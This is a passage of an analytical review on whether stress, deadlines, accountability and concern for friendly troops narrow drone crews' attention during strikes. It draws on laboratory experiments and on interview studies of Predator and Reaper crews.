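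*UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia, 2026) reports interviews conducted between March and June 2026 with 39 Ukrainian veterans who had flown drones. Many found reconnaissance and supporting assault teams mentally hard, because they could watch the enemy but not strike, and felt helpless when their own side was in trouble. Lee's British crews, in no danger themselves, also described the strain of being unable to intervene. Most people in both groups said the screen did not make the fighting feel unreal, though a few Ukrainians had coped by treating it as a game.

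The differences between the groups are harder to interpret. The Ukrainians were defending their own country and flew other types of drone, and 27 of the 39 had already fought in another role. Some front-line pilots go to war after a 15-day course, while Reaper crews train for far longer. If Ukrainian pilots missed more peripheral cues than remote crews, danger would be only one of several possible reasons. That comparison can't be made yet, because the interviews with both groups covered experience and health, and no one tested what the pilots noticed.

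### Attention during a strike

A search found no studies that measured attention in real crews during a strike. The closest was a 2006 report on fatigue for the US Air Force's 311th Performance Enhancement Directorate. Researchers tested the vigilance and thinking of Predator crews on rotating shifts, but not during attacks. Indirect evidence comes from interviews with crews about what they remember, investigations of individual strikes that went wrong, and experiments that measure attention in simulators, where no lives are at stake.

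Symptom rates do not show whether crews are under enough stress on duty to miss things, because symptoms can depend on what a crew saw, while narrowing concerns what it failed to see. Suppose that two crews each kill a bystander. The first crew saw him, believed that the attack was justified and fired, and its members have nightmares for years. The second crew never noticed him and never learns that he was there, so its members sleep well. A survey of symptoms would count only the first crew as harmed, even though it was the second that missed a cue.

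Symptom rates also have too many causes to show how much stress crews feel on duty. If long shifts cause much of the distress, a squadron could halve its rate by hiring more people without changing the minute before a strike. The rate could also fall because the most troubled people leave, a possibility Colon Rivera and colleagues raise about their own results. Distress could itself weaken attention, since Norrholm and colleagues list poor concentration among drone crews' symptoms, but it would more likely cause a general decline than a loss confined to peripheral cues.

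The next large American study is unlikely to settle the matter. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to study the mental health of drone crews and the analysts who work with them, and to report by December 2026. According to Army Times, the study must cover PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury, and compare the rates with those of conventional combat aircrew and of troops in non-combat flying roles. It must also examine stressors such as shift work and seeing civilian casualties. The comparison groups would improve on many earlier surveys, but the requirements do not include a test of attention.

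Such a test looks feasible. In a 2015 report, the Air Force Research Laboratory found that several eye measures and one heart measure tracked changes in workload when people followed targets with a drone. Workload differs from attentional narrowing, but the same equipment could record where a crew member looks during a strike and during a routine watch. Researchers could then check the recorded video and chat messages for cues that the crew had available but did not use. They could collect enough cases without waiting for many deadly strikes, because crews also feel the surge of adrenaline when they prepare to fire and then do not, which happens more often.

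## Time pressure

If eye-tracking showed that crews look at less of the scene during a strike than on a routine watch, stress would be only one possible reason. Crews also have less time during a strike, and even a calm person will miss things when short of time.

### How a deadline removes cues

People seem to cope with a deadline in three steps, according to Payne, Bettman and Johnson's *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986). They first work faster. If that is not enough, they focus on the information they consider most important and ignore the rest. If they are still short of time, they switch to a simpler decision rule.

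Suppose a supervisor must make six checks before approving a strike. In order of priority, they are whether the target matches its description, whether the aim is right, whether anyone is nearby, whether friendly troops are clear, how old the video is, and whether anyone has raised a doubt in the chat window. Each check takes 5 seconds, so all six take 30. If he had only 12 seconds and kept the same pace, he would finish two. If he cut each check to 3 seconds, he would finish four, but he would still skip the age of the video and any doubt in the chat window. If he had only 5 seconds, he might switch to a simpler rule, such as approving any target that matches its description.

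This supervisor loses two cues even though he is not afraid. He may also lose others, because he is more likely to overlook a bystander when he has 3 seconds instead of 5.

Payne and colleagues also tested time limits in a computer simulation, where fear could not affect the results. They programmed ten rules for choosing between options and limited the number of steps each rule could take. The most thorough rule weighs every feature of every option by its importance. On a scale where random choice scores 0, this rule scores 1 by definition when its steps are unlimited. With a limit of 50 steps, its score on one kind of problem fell to 0.2. Another rule takes the most important feature, rejects every option that falls short on it, and then moves on to the next feature. Its score fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and under the tightest limit it was the most accurate of the ten rules on three of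 the four kinds of problem. Ignoring some features can therefore lead to the most accurate choices when time is short, provided that the person ranks the features correctly.

### What people do with 15 seconds

The best-known early work on people is Wright's 1974 article *The Harassed Decision Maker*. According to Payne and colleagues, Wright found that people give more weight to the most important evidence when time is short. But Wright warned that comparing the evidence people receive with the judgements they make does not generally reveal how they reached those judgements.

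Payne and colleagues therefore recorded what people looked at. Sixteen students chose between four gambles. Each gamble had four possible payoffs, none above $9.99, and the same four probabilities applied to all the gambles. These numbers were hidden behind 20 boxes on a computer screen, and students opened a box by moving the mouse to it. They had 15 seconds for each of half of the 40 problems and no time limit for the rest. In a second experiment, with ten other students, the time limit was 25 seconds.

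| Average per problem | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit (second experiment) | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times a student opened a box | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds spent on each opening | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of looking time spent on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

With 15 seconds, the students opened boxes fewer than 17 times, so on average at least three of the 20 boxes stayed shut. They spent about 8 of the 15 seconds looking into boxes. At their unhurried pace they would have made about 12 openings in that time, so working faster gave them four or five more. They also shifted their attention towards the most likely outcome, but only by 3 percentage points. With 25 seconds, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.067).

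The evidence for the switch to a simpler rule is weaker. With 15 seconds, the students were slightly more inclined to compare the gambles one feature at a time, as many simple rules require, but the change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). They also divided their time less evenly between the features, a change that was significant. With 25 seconds, neither change appeared. Payne and colleagues infer that people speed up first and change rules last. This is reasonable, but the study compared two small groups and did not follow the same people as the limit tightened.

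The students made worse choices under the 15-second limit at first, but in the second half of the session they did about as well as they did without a limit. Crews may also learn which cues they can safely ignore. The students' task was easier, though, because the probabilities on the screen showed them exactly how much each payoff mattered. Crews have to judge the importance of each cue themselves, and a doubt in the chat window may be trivial on most days but occasionally decisive.

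Crews may also have no fixed deadline, only a target that could leave at any moment. *When time is money* describes experiments on this kind of pressure, in which people stood to gain less the longer they took. They mostly adapted, but under this pressure they did worse when their goal was to be accurate than when it was to save effort. Presumably they kept checking for too long. If so, ordering crews to be careful could make their decisions worse when delay is harmful.

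### Telling a shortage of time from narrowing

An experiment could separate the effects of stress and lack of time by varying them independently. Suppose the supervisor has the full 30 seconds for his six checks but dreads making a mistake. If only the deadline had made him skip checks, he should now make all six, and that result would mean stress had not narrowed his attention enough to matter. If he still skips the age of the video and the chat window, lack of time cannot be the reason. Omissions caused by narrowing should continue for as long as the stress lasts.

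Deadlines are themselves stressful, so such an experiment has to induce stress by some means other than time pressure. If a hurried supervisor gets more time and notices the chat window again, the reason may be either the extra time or the reduced stress.

Stress could also make a supervisor miss a cue by slowing him down. If he needs 4 seconds for each check when frightened instead of the usual 3, he will finish only three checks in 12 seconds instead of four, but he could still finish all six in 30 seconds. Stress would then have made him miss the cue without narrowing his attention, and he would catch it if he had more time.

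A shortage of time is unlikely to explain the attentional narrowing in some of the experiments on stress. The men in the false dive worked through the rings at their own pace and still missed lights. In the experiment with loud beeps, Booth told both groups to answer as quickly and accurately as possible, so hurry alone cannot explain why the group that heard the loud beeps showed less interference.

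### Older Stroop experiments

Drive theory, which the psychologists Hull and Spence developed in the 1940s and 1950s, predicts the opposite of narrowing on the Stroop task. In this theory, the strength of a response is the person's drive multiplied by the strength of the habit behind the response. Reading a word is a stronger habit than naming a colour. If the two habits have strengths of 6 and 4, reading is ahead by 2 at a drive of 1. If stress doubles the drive, reading is ahead by 4, and the word should be harder to ignore.

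Hochman (1971), in *The Effects of Drive Level, Non-Contingent Success-Failure Feedback, and Stimulus Conflictfulness*, tested drive theory on 90 women, half of whom had scored in the top 15 per cent on an anxiety questionnaire and half in the bottom 15 per cent. They named the colours of 80 patches, then of 80 nonsense syllables, then of 80 colour words in mismatched ink. Regardless of actual performance, one group was told it was doing well and another that it was doing badly, while a third received no feedback. Under drive theory, both kinds of feedback should raise drive and so affect performance in the same direction.

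Hochman concluded that the formula was inadequate and that a more promising explanation was that people differ in which kinds of stress disrupt them. That matters for choosing remote operators, because someone who stays calm under fire may not stay calm under criticism. The experiment is less useful on deadlines, because Hochman told all the women that he was timing them and to work for both speed and accuracy, so there was no unhurried group for comparison.

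Chajut and Algom (2003), in *Selective attention improves under stress*, compared narrowing with two other theories. In one, stress uses up attention, so people become worse at ignoring distractions. In the other, stress makes irrelevant information especially likely to come to mind, as when someone tries not to think about something and thinks of little else. Their results supported narrowing, because people under stress became better at attending only to what the task required. Booth's objection to the shock experiment by Hu and colleagues also applies here, because on some Stroop trials the word matched the ink color.

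Even without that problem, less Stroop interference is hard to interpret when the stress comes from a deadline, because the word is never useful and hurried people may decide to ignore it. A better test would use a secondary cue that gives people some useful information.

### A mock interview and a 40-second limit

Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025), in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, combined a source of stress unrelated to time pressure with a time-limited task. Forty-two people, mostly students in Melbourne, each attended two laboratory sessions. One began with a mock job interview and hard mental arithmetic, the other with a similar but undemanding exercise. After each, participants spent about an hour on 72 puzzles. Each puzzle gave the weights and values of eight items, and participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any selection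 would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. They earned 70 Australian cents for each correct answer.

In *Stressed and rushed?*, an article for the University of Melbourne's *Pursuit*, the researchers write that stress had little or no effect on the quality of decisions unless it came with time pressure. The results in their paper are less clear-cut. The main analysis covers the 27 participants whose cortisol, a stress hormone, clearly rose after the interview. Across all their puzzles, accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in cortisol. Doroc and colleagues found a drop of 4.5 points on puzzles where participants used all their time and 0.7 points on the rest, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance.

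This is weaker evidence about deadlines than it may seem, because the researchers did not vary the time limit. They counted a puzzle as done under time pressure if the participant used all 40 seconds, which happened on 36 per cent of the puzzles. People tend to run out of time on the puzzles they find hardest, so difficulty could explain part of the pattern. The researchers also made this comparison only after noticing the pattern in their data. A proper test would randomly give people 20 seconds for some puzzles and 60 for others. Participants with higher cortisol did run out of time slightly more often, which fits the idea that stress can make people miss cues by slowing them down.

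Stressed participants who ran out of time were right on only 57 per cent of the puzzles that had a solution, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They had become more likely to answer that there was no solution, presumably because they had not found one, which looks like a switch to a simpler rule. A supervisor with 12 seconds to find a reason to stop a strike could make the same mistake and conclude that there is no reason because he has not found one.

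Eye-tracking did not show narrowing. After the interview, participants looked at slightly more items than in the calm session, but only by about a tenth of an item per puzzle. They seemed to spend less time on each item, though a fuller analysis did not confirm this. The puzzles were also a poor test of narrowing, because any item could be part of the solution, so none was clearly peripheral.

The kind of stress may matter as well. Cortisol stays high for most of an hour, but the participants' pupils were wider than in the calm session only during the first 12 puzzles, so most of the data come from people whose initial alarm had faded. Lee's sensor operator guided his missile for half a minute and would still have been in that initial alarm the whole time.

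### Stress and a crowded display

Someone who has less time to take in a scene has less attention to spare, as does someone whose main task involves a crowded picture. A task's perceptual load is the amount it requires a person to perceive. When the load is low, some of the person's spare attention goes involuntarily to irrelevant things, which usually makes them more distracted than they would be under a high load. If stress also uses up attention, one might expect people under both stress and a high load to be the hardest to distract.

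*Acute Stress and Perceptual Load Consume the Same Attentional Resources* (Tiferet-Dweck, Hensel and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2012 experiment by Sato and colleagues in which people responded to an arrow while ignoring the arrows beside it. Stress or a high perceptual load alone made the neighbouring arrows less distracting, but the two together made them more distracting. Sato and colleagues proposed that stress and load draw on a single supply of attention. In their account, either one alone uses up the attention that would have gone to distractors, but together they leave too little for the task itself, which includes telling the target from its neighbours.

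Braunstein-Bercovitz found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with negative priming, the delay in responding to something a person has just ignored, but concluded that stress and load act through different processes. A short delay could mean either that people never took in the distraction or that they took it in and failed to suppress it.

Tiferet-Dweck and colleagues tested 34 students, half of whom had just been through a stressful mock interview. The students searched a ring of letters for an X or an N. The ring held two letters under low load and six under high load, and on two-thirds of the trials a picture they were supposed to ignore appeared in the middle. The picture slowed the calm group's responses at both loads, but slowed the stressed group's only at low load. In a repeat of the experiment, stressed participants were less likely to perceive the pictures under high load.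 Stress and high load together made people harder to distract, which matches the simpler prediction.

The two experiments may conflict because they varied load differently. In the arrow experiment, the researchers raised the load by adding neighbouring arrows, which also added distractions. In the letter experiment, they changed the number of letters but kept the picture the same size, which is a cleaner way to vary load. But with only 17 people in each group, the letter experiment can't settle the matter. Tiferet-Dweck and colleagues also review work by Rossi and Pourtois, who found that load affected performance on a visual task, while the threat of an unpleasant sound or of negative feedback did not.

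Stress can increase distraction even in a fairly simple task. In *Acute stress is associated with increased auditory distraction*, people sorted visual targets, each shown after a sound. Unexpected noises or words distracted everyone, but stressed people more so, especially early in the session. *Acute stress impairs attentional control and emotional processing in social anxiety* reports that when people only had to look at pictures, their brain responses were weaker under stress at every stage from early vision onwards. That resembles a general decline more than a loss confined to peripheral cues.

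These results do not fit easily with a simple narrowing account, in which stress always makes people use fewer of the less important cues. Stress may narrow attention only while a person has enough attention left to tell the important cues from the rest. A sensor operator following one lorry along an empty road might stop noticing the conversation behind his chair, as in the 1959 hypothesis. In a crowded market, under the same stress, he might be distracted by the conversation and lose sight of the lorry.

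## Accountability and being judged

The mock interviews before the puzzles and the letter search caused stress because strangers were judging the participants, who were in no danger. Drone crews also work in front of people who judge them.

### Who judges a drone crew

The commander who approves a strike, a legal adviser and analysts at other bases may all watch a drone crew's video live, and Lee counts this audience among the pressures of a strike. The video is usually recorded too. If civilians are reported killed, investigators can replay it, read the chat messages and question the crew. They can ask whether the crew identified the target properly, looked for bystanders, had permission to fire and passed on any doubts. Investigators can check much of the crew's account second by second, whereas an infantryman's account of a firefight may rest largely on memory.

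An inquiry can end someone's career or lose them their colleagues' respect, though it cannot physically injure them. Social-evaluative threat is the expected harm to one's standing from other people's judgement.

*Pressure in the spotlight* (Pennanen and Oksama, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of pressure, following earlier work by DeCaro and colleagues. Monitoring pressure comes from having an audience. In theory, it makes people attend too closely to their own movements, which disrupts skills they normally perform without thinking. Outcome pressure comes from needing a particular result, and is expected to fill the mind with worries about failure and leave less attention for decisions. An experiment on returning table tennis serves fits this theory. An audience made people's shots less accurate but did not affect their choice of shot, while outcome pressure affected their choice of shot but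 not their accuracy.

Crews are watched and also fear a bad result. If the theory is right, being watched could impair the sensor operator's hand control, and fear of a bad result could impair the decision to fire. The first effect is not attentional narrowing, because it concerns movement, and the second may not be either, because it could be a general decline in performance.

### The Trier test

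Much of the laboratory research on social-evaluative threat uses the Trier Social Stress Test, which Kirschbaum, Pirke and Hellhammer published in 1993. After a few minutes of preparation, the participant gives a mock job-application speech to a panel of strangers who show no reaction. In the usual version, the participant then does mental arithmetic in front of the same panel. Participants cannot tell how well they are doing and cannot win the panel over. The test reliably raises cortisol.

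Herten, Otto and Wolf (2017), in *The role of eye fixation in memory enhancement under stress*, tracked what people looked at during the test. They tested 63 students and analysed data from 55, all of whom wore eye-tracking glasses. One group talked about their own character for ten minutes to a cold panel while a video camera ran. The other group talked to a friendly panel about a topic of their choice, without the camera. In each session, the panel used ten "central" office objects, including a stapler and a water bottle, and left ten "peripheral" ones, including a mug and a pair of scissors, untouched.

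Students who faced the cold panel looked at the objects about 165 times on average, compared with 60 for those who did not. They spent longer looking at the central objects. Narrowing should also have reduced the time they spent looking at the peripheral objects, but that time did not differ reliably between the groups. The next day, the students who had faced the cold panel also remembered more of the objects.

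The stressed students spent less time looking at the panel's faces. Herten and colleagues think the students were avoiding an unpleasant gaze, which is plausible. But the other panel was friendly and responded to what students said, which also made its faces more worth looking at, so stress may not be the whole reason for the difference.

The objects are also a poor match for a weapon operator's cues. They were central only because the judges handled them, and they would not have helped anyone give a better speech. Participants kept looking back at the clipboards the panel was taking notes on, perhaps for signs of what the judges thought of them. A drone crew might similarly listen closely to a commander's tone of voice, which would leave less attention for the picture.

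In the experiment, amylase, the enzyme that Valenzano and colleagues measured in Italian crews, rose in both groups, with no reliable difference between them. Cortisol and unpleasant feelings rose only in the group with the cold panel. If amylase is a fair guide to arousal, the groups were about equally aroused but only one was under threat, so arousal alone is unlikely to explain why they looked at different things.

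### An audience and a camera

A clearer test of narrowing needs a main task, and *Cognitive tunneling* reports an experiment that placed one at the edge of vision. High-school volunteers had to tell visual signals apart as quickly as they could, either alone or in front of an audience that judged them. If stress narrows the field of vision, the audience should have slowed their responses. If it narrows attention to whatever matters most, performance should have held up.

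The results partly supported the second prediction. They are some evidence that a judging audience does not simply make people miss what is at the edges of a display. However, steady performance on the main task does not show whether people missed cues that were less important.

Pennanen and Oksama measured attention to more and less important cues in 30 Finnish students. Four pointers on a screen each moved towards a mark, and the students had to reset each pointer as it reached the mark. One pointer needed a reset about every 3 seconds and the others about every 6, 9 and 12 seconds. Students gained 10 points for a precise reset and lost 2 for a missed one, so the fastest pointer mattered most. Narrowing would have shown up as more time looking at that pointer and less at the slowest.

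Each student did the task under three conditions. In one, they were alone. In another, the experimenter stood behind them with a video camera and told them that other researchers might use the film to evaluate them. In the third, they were alone but believed that they and a partner (who did not exist) would each receive €10 only if they improved their score by 20 per cent.

Neither kind of pressure changed where the students looked. They looked at the fastest pointer about 40 per cent of the time and at each of the others between 15 and 23 per cent. Average scores hardly changed, at 126 alone, 124 on camera and 128 with the bonus at stake.

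This is the most direct evidence that an audience does not narrow attention, but the pressure may have been too weak. The students' pupils widened, but their anxiety scores did not reliably increase, and some later told the researchers they had been sceptical about the instructions. The task also sounded an alarm every second when a student neglected a pointer, which Pennanen and Oksama suggest could have prevented narrowing. No such alarm would alert an operator to a doubt that appears silently in a chat window.

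The researchers looked separately at the 15 students whose pupils had widened most under pressure. These students' scores fell from 136 when they were alone to 109 when they were on camera. They reset the pointers too early about 40 times instead of 28, but still looked at the same places. Being watched seems to have affected their hand movements but not their attention. Pennanen and Oksama had not planned this comparison and did not correct for the number of tests, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, a sensor operator who is being watched could see everything in the picture and still aim less well.

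### Pressure that increases distraction

Chu's 2013 University of Illinois dissertation, *Selective Attention Under Different Pressure Sources and Perceptual Loads*, found that outcome pressure can have the opposite effect to narrowing. Participants searched a ring of six letters for an X or an N while ignoring another X or N outside the search set. This distractor appeared in the middle of the ring in the first experiment and to one side in the second. The other five letters in the ring were all Os in the easy displays and a mixture in the hard ones. People usually took longer to answer when the distractor did not match the target. Narrowing should reduce this delay, as it should with the word in the Stroop task.

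After one block of trials, half the participants heard that they could double their $10 payment if they and a partner both improved by 20 per cent, and that the partner had already done so. This partner did not exist either. The average delays in the second block were as follows.

| Delay from a mismatched letter (milliseconds) | No bonus | Bonus at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Easy display, letter in the middle | 59 | 70 |
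| Hard display, letter in the middle | 6 | 55 |
| Easy display, letter to one side | about 24 | about 24 |
| Hard display, letter to one side | -6 | 26 |

When the displays were hard, people under no pressure had almost no attention left for the extra letter, but with the bonus at stake, the letter distracted them again wherever it appeared. Chu concluded that outcome pressure weakens people's control over what they attend to and does not produce tunnel vision.

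The hard displays could hardly have shown narrowing, because the delay without pressure was already close to zero. On the easy displays, the delay had room to fall but did not. In a third experiment, pressure again made people more distracted by letters, but not by irrelevant pictures. In a fourth, which used happy and sad faces made of punctuation marks, pressure had no effect. Pressure may therefore weaken people's ability to ignore things that resemble the target, such as a second white lorry, more than their ability to ignore things that look nothing like it.

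These experiments were more about winning a bonus than about social standing. Chu also tried to create acute stress in a third group, but the method did not work, and the dissertation leaves out that group's results. In the experiment on stress and load discussed earlier, Sato and colleagues did create stress, by having people speak to a video camera for five minutes about their own strengths and weaknesses. These people, too, were more distractible than usual when the display was hard, but they were less distractible than usual when it was easy.

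Worry about failing may also slow people down. *I'm going to fail!* tested working memory in people who were anxious about their performance. The anxiety made threatening distractions more disruptive and slowed people's responses, but did not make their answers less accurate overall. Under a deadline, such slowing could leave a crew too little time for some of its checks.

A crew may also have to keep flying during an inquiry into an earlier strike. Chu describes a comparable 2009 study by Liston, McEwen and Casey, in which medical students had been under stress for weeks while preparing for a licensing exam. The stress impaired their control of attention on a laboratory task unrelated to the exam. That looks more like a general decline than narrowing, and it suggests that an inquiry could affect strikes that nobody is investigating.

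### Mild stress and stress that has passed

*Mild acute stress improves response speed without impairing accuracy or interference control* (Shields, Rivers and colleagues, 2019) used ice water to cause stress. Fifty students held a hand in it for three minutes while sitting beside others who were doing the same and were free to chat. Another 57 used lukewarm water. The researchers used company to keep the stress mild, and the students' cortisol rose by only about a fifth.

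The students then reported the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows on either side. Arrows that pointed the other way slowed both groups by about 40 milliseconds, with no reliable difference between them, and stress did not affect accuracy. At the start of the task, the stressed group was about 23 milliseconds faster than the other group. In a model of the responses, the extra speed came from carrying out the chosen movement faster, not from better attention. In a second task, which tracked mouse movements, stressed students followed much the same paths as the others but moved faster.

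With 107 participants, this is one of the larger experiments on stress and distraction, and there was plenty of interference that narrowing could have reduced. It is good evidence that mild stress need not narrow attention. But nobody was judging the students, so it provides little evidence about the effect of an audience. It is also a reason to be careful when interpreting crew members' faster reactions under pressure, since speed alone does not show that they are focusing better or missing anything.

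Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum used stronger stress in two experiments published in 2024, each with 72 people. In the first, participants held a hand in ice water in front of a camera while an unfriendly observer watched. In the second, participants gave a speech in a version of the Trier test and could see themselves on a large television screen. Afterwards, they looked at large letters made of small ones, such as an H made of Ls, and had to name either the large letter or the small ones. If stress made people concentrate on details, they should have been relatively quicker with the small letters.

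Stress had no reliable effect in either experiment. The combined data were only about three times as likely if stress had no effect as if it had one, which is weak support for no effect. The researchers had expected no effect because participants began the letter task 15 to 25 minutes after the stress ended, when cortisol was near its peak but the initial alarm had faded. The results suggest that raised cortisol is not enough to narrow attention, but they don't show what happens while the panel is still watching. Preferring details to wholes is also different from neglecting unimportant cues, because a small detail can be the most important thing in a picture.

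### Answering for the decision or for its result

Accountability also affects how people think before they are under pressure, when they know they will have to explain themselves. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability weakens people's biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. The effect depends partly on whether people must answer for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability).

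Suppose a supervisor stops an attack because the video is old, and the target turns out to have been genuine. Someone who judged only the outcome would call this a failure, but someone who judged the process would probably call it a good decision.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that process accountability has led to better judgements in most experiments. People who had to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities more realistically and were less likely to persist with a failing choice just because they had already invested in it. The last finding could matter to a crew that has followed one vehicle for hours and is reluctant to believe it is the wrong one.

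Patil and colleagues describe two explanations. The first is that outcome accountability may cause so much stress that thinking becomes rigid, while people who answer for their methods feel safe as long as they can defend them. The second is that process accountability directs attention to how to make a good decision, while people held to outcomes are told to be right but not how. The first explanation is close to attentional narrowing, but it concerns deliberate judgement more than what people see.

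In three studies of judgements based on several cues, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga challenged the view that process accountability is always better than outcome accountability (*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, 2011). According to Patil and colleagues, outcome accountability made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks that required them to consider the cues as a whole. Identifying a target can also require this. A man carrying a long object may look like a fighter beside a checkpoint and like a farmer in a field, so a crew that worked through the cues one at a time could misread him.

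Patil and colleagues also doubt that the usual laboratory result applies to organisations. In most of the experiments, people who had to explain their methods did not know which methods their judges preferred. Considering several sides was the safest approach because almost anyone would accept it. In an organisation with written procedures, people know which methods will be accepted, and they can protect themselves by following the procedure even when it is inadequate.

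The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently in other ways. People who answered for their methods were usually interviewed by someone interested in their reasoning, while some of those who answered for results were only offered money. Part of the advantage of answering for methods could come from being treated with respect. Patil and colleagues point out that asking people to "justify" their views sends a different message from asking them to help others understand those views.

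The audience's wishes can also distort judgement. *Do the Right Thing* used staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and found that accountability sometimes made them favour information that would be acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. A crew that knows its commander wants a strike could give too much weight to signs that the target is genuine, while a crew that expects hard questions from a lawyer could have the opposite bias.

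### Which kind military review imposes

Formally, military review is mostly about process. Rules of engagement set out what a crew must establish before it fires, and the law of armed conflict generally judges an attacker on the information reasonably available at the time. But the outcome often determines whether anyone investigates. A strike that kills a child can lead to months of questions even if the crew was careful, and carelessness may attract little attention if the intended target dies. Crews therefore have reason to fear a bad result even if the inquiry is about their methods.

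The process that crews answer for also differs from the one in most experiments, because it consists largely of known rules and checklists. This should make crews less likely to miss the cues on the list. If a crew has to state how many civilians are near the target, then looking for civilians is part of the main task, and narrowing would make the crew less likely to forget it. But a crew could complete every check and still ignore a cue that no rule mentions, such as a driver behaving oddly for a man in a hurry to escape.

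The evidence that social-evaluative threat narrows what people notice is mixed. Sato's speakers became less distractible when the display was easy, but Herten's stressed students did not neglect peripheral objects, and a camera did not change where the Finnish students looked. None of these experiments put a career at risk, so stronger fear could still narrow attention. The evidence that accountability can widen thinking is better, but it mostly comes from people with time to deliberate. Process accountability is more likely to help a crew during hours of watching than in the half-minute when a missile is in the air.

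Accountability probably widens a crew's search when the crew expects open-minded questions about what it considered and why, and narrows it when the crew expects blame for the result or a check against a list. An air force that wanted crews to search more widely could question them about a random sample of their missions, including those that went well and those that ended without a shot, so that crews could not assume a good result would excuse a poor search.

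## Responsibility for the lives of friendly forces

When soldiers on the ground come under fire, a drone crew may worry more about whether those soldiers will survive than about its own reputation. *Avengers in Wrath* (Blair and House, 2017) describes crews who hear the emotion in a soldier's voice over the radio, often with gunfire in the background. Dave Blair flew gunships over Iraq before he flew Predators, and Karen House counselled drone crews. In their account, remote crews must kill to save someone else, unlike ordinary combatants, who must kill to save themselves.

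Responsibility for the lives of friendly troops may narrow a crew's attention by putting it under stress. The crew hears and sees that troops are under fire, and judges that some of them will die if it fails. That judgement is stressful and raises arousal. The crew would then give priority to finding and stopping the attacker, and use fewer of the cues that do not help with that task.

Suppose gunmen in a line of trees are firing at a patrol. The central cues are the muzzle flashes, the patrol's position and the controller's spoken request for a missile. A farmer lying behind a wall near the trees and a chat message about a second patrol moving towards them are peripheral. If the argument is right, a crew with a strong wish to protect the patrol will find the gunmen quickly but will be more likely than usual to miss the farmer and the message. Missing the message could endanger the second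 patrol.

The farmer's death would not show that the crew had overlooked him, because they may have seen him and decided that the danger to the patrol outweighed the danger to him. In that case, they would have used his presence as a cue even though they still fired. Blair and House describe crews weighing lives in this way and think the balance is often clear when troops are under fire.

### Interviews with 111 crew members

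Joseph Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown the F-16 and armed drones, collected figures on how crews react when troops are in danger. For a 2015 thesis, he interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed people with a drone's weapons.

All but three of the operators remembered physical signs of nerves around their first strike, such as sweating or a faster heartbeat. One person's hand shook so badly that it was hard to press the buttons. Another could barely speak and needed a minute to recover before the crew could fire. Both had trouble with the central task itself, which looks more like a general decline in performance than attentional narrowing. Almost everyone was nervous during a first strike, regardless of who was in danger, so the figure doesn't show whether danger to troops adds to the stress.

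Campo's questions about emotions are more useful for that. After their first strike, 82 people (74 per cent) had a significant emotional reaction. Sixty-three reported positive feelings such as pride, 36 (32 per cent) reported negative ones such as sadness or anger, and some reported both. Campo then compared first strikes with strikes in which friendly troops were in danger and strikes that caused or nearly caused unintended casualties. The first-strike figures are slightly lower in this comparison because he adjusted them for nine reactions that also belonged to one of the other categories.

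| Share reporting each reaction | First strike | Friendly troops in danger | Actual or near unintended casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any emotional reaction | 71.6% | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| Negative reaction | 27.9% | 52.6% | 72.7% |
| Negative reaction that disrupted work or social life | 5.5% | 15.8% | 27.3% |
| Negative reaction the person had not got over | 5.5% | 10.5% | 18.2% |

Negative reactions were more common when troops were in danger than after first strikes, and the difference just reached significance (p = 0.05). The difference in reactions of any kind was not significant, and neither were the differences in the last two rows.

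Campo writes that crews supporting troops in danger were 3.0 times more likely to react negatively, but this figure is an odds ratio. When troops were in danger, 52.6% of people reacted negatively, compared with 27.9% for first strikes, so negative reactions were 1.9 times as common. The odds, meaning the share who reacted negatively divided by the share who did not, were 1.11 and 0.39. Their ratio is about 2.9, close to Campo's figure.

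Even that smaller ratio is uncertain. Campo withheld the number of events for operational reasons, but all four percentages for troops in danger fit a total of 19 events, with 17 reactions of any kind and 10 negative ones. If the total was 19, one fewer negative reaction would probably have made the difference statistically insignificant. Campo's tests also assume that the two groups contain different people, but one crew member could describe both a first strike and a later strike in support of troops.

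The total is also too small to include every strike of this kind. One pilot said that troops had been fighting or under threat in nearly all of his eleven strikes. To keep the interviews short, Campo did not ask about feelings after each strike, so people may have described the strikes they remembered best, which were probably among the most upsetting. The rate of negative reactions to an ordinary strike in support of troops is therefore probably lower than 52.6 per cent.

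Crews reacted negatively most often after strikes that caused or nearly caused unintended casualties, so they evidently care about bystanders as well as soldiers. Crews that dread hitting bystanders may treat them as a central cue, which would counteract any narrowing that danger to the troops might cause.

### Danger to troops and harm to troops

Campo looked more closely at six people who had strongly negative reactions to missions with troops in danger. In four of these missions a friendly soldier died, and in a fifth there was another friendly casualty. In the sixth, the crew's own missile malfunctioned and nearly hit the troops. The distress may therefore have come more from what happened to the soldiers than from the danger they had been in. If so, it came too late to affect what the crew noticed.

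Crew members were often happy when such missions went well. Four pilots felt euphoric for more than a day after a strike, which they attributed to the success of the mission and the removal of a threat to friendly forces. They may have been just as tense during the attack as the crew members who later grieved. Feelings afterwards depend heavily on the outcome, so they are a poor guide to stress during the attack.

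The pilot with eleven strikes had no strong reaction to any of them, but he was deeply affected by a mission in the summer of 2012 in which he did not fire. A hidden sniper was shooting at troops who had already taken casualties, and killed a soldier while the pilot was searching for him. More than two years later, the pilot became tearful telling Campo about it, although he had never met or spoken to the soldier. The story is good evidence that a remote crew can care intensely about soldiers it knows only as a few pixels. But it doesn't show attentional narrowing, because the pilot was looking for the sniper, who may not have been visible at all.

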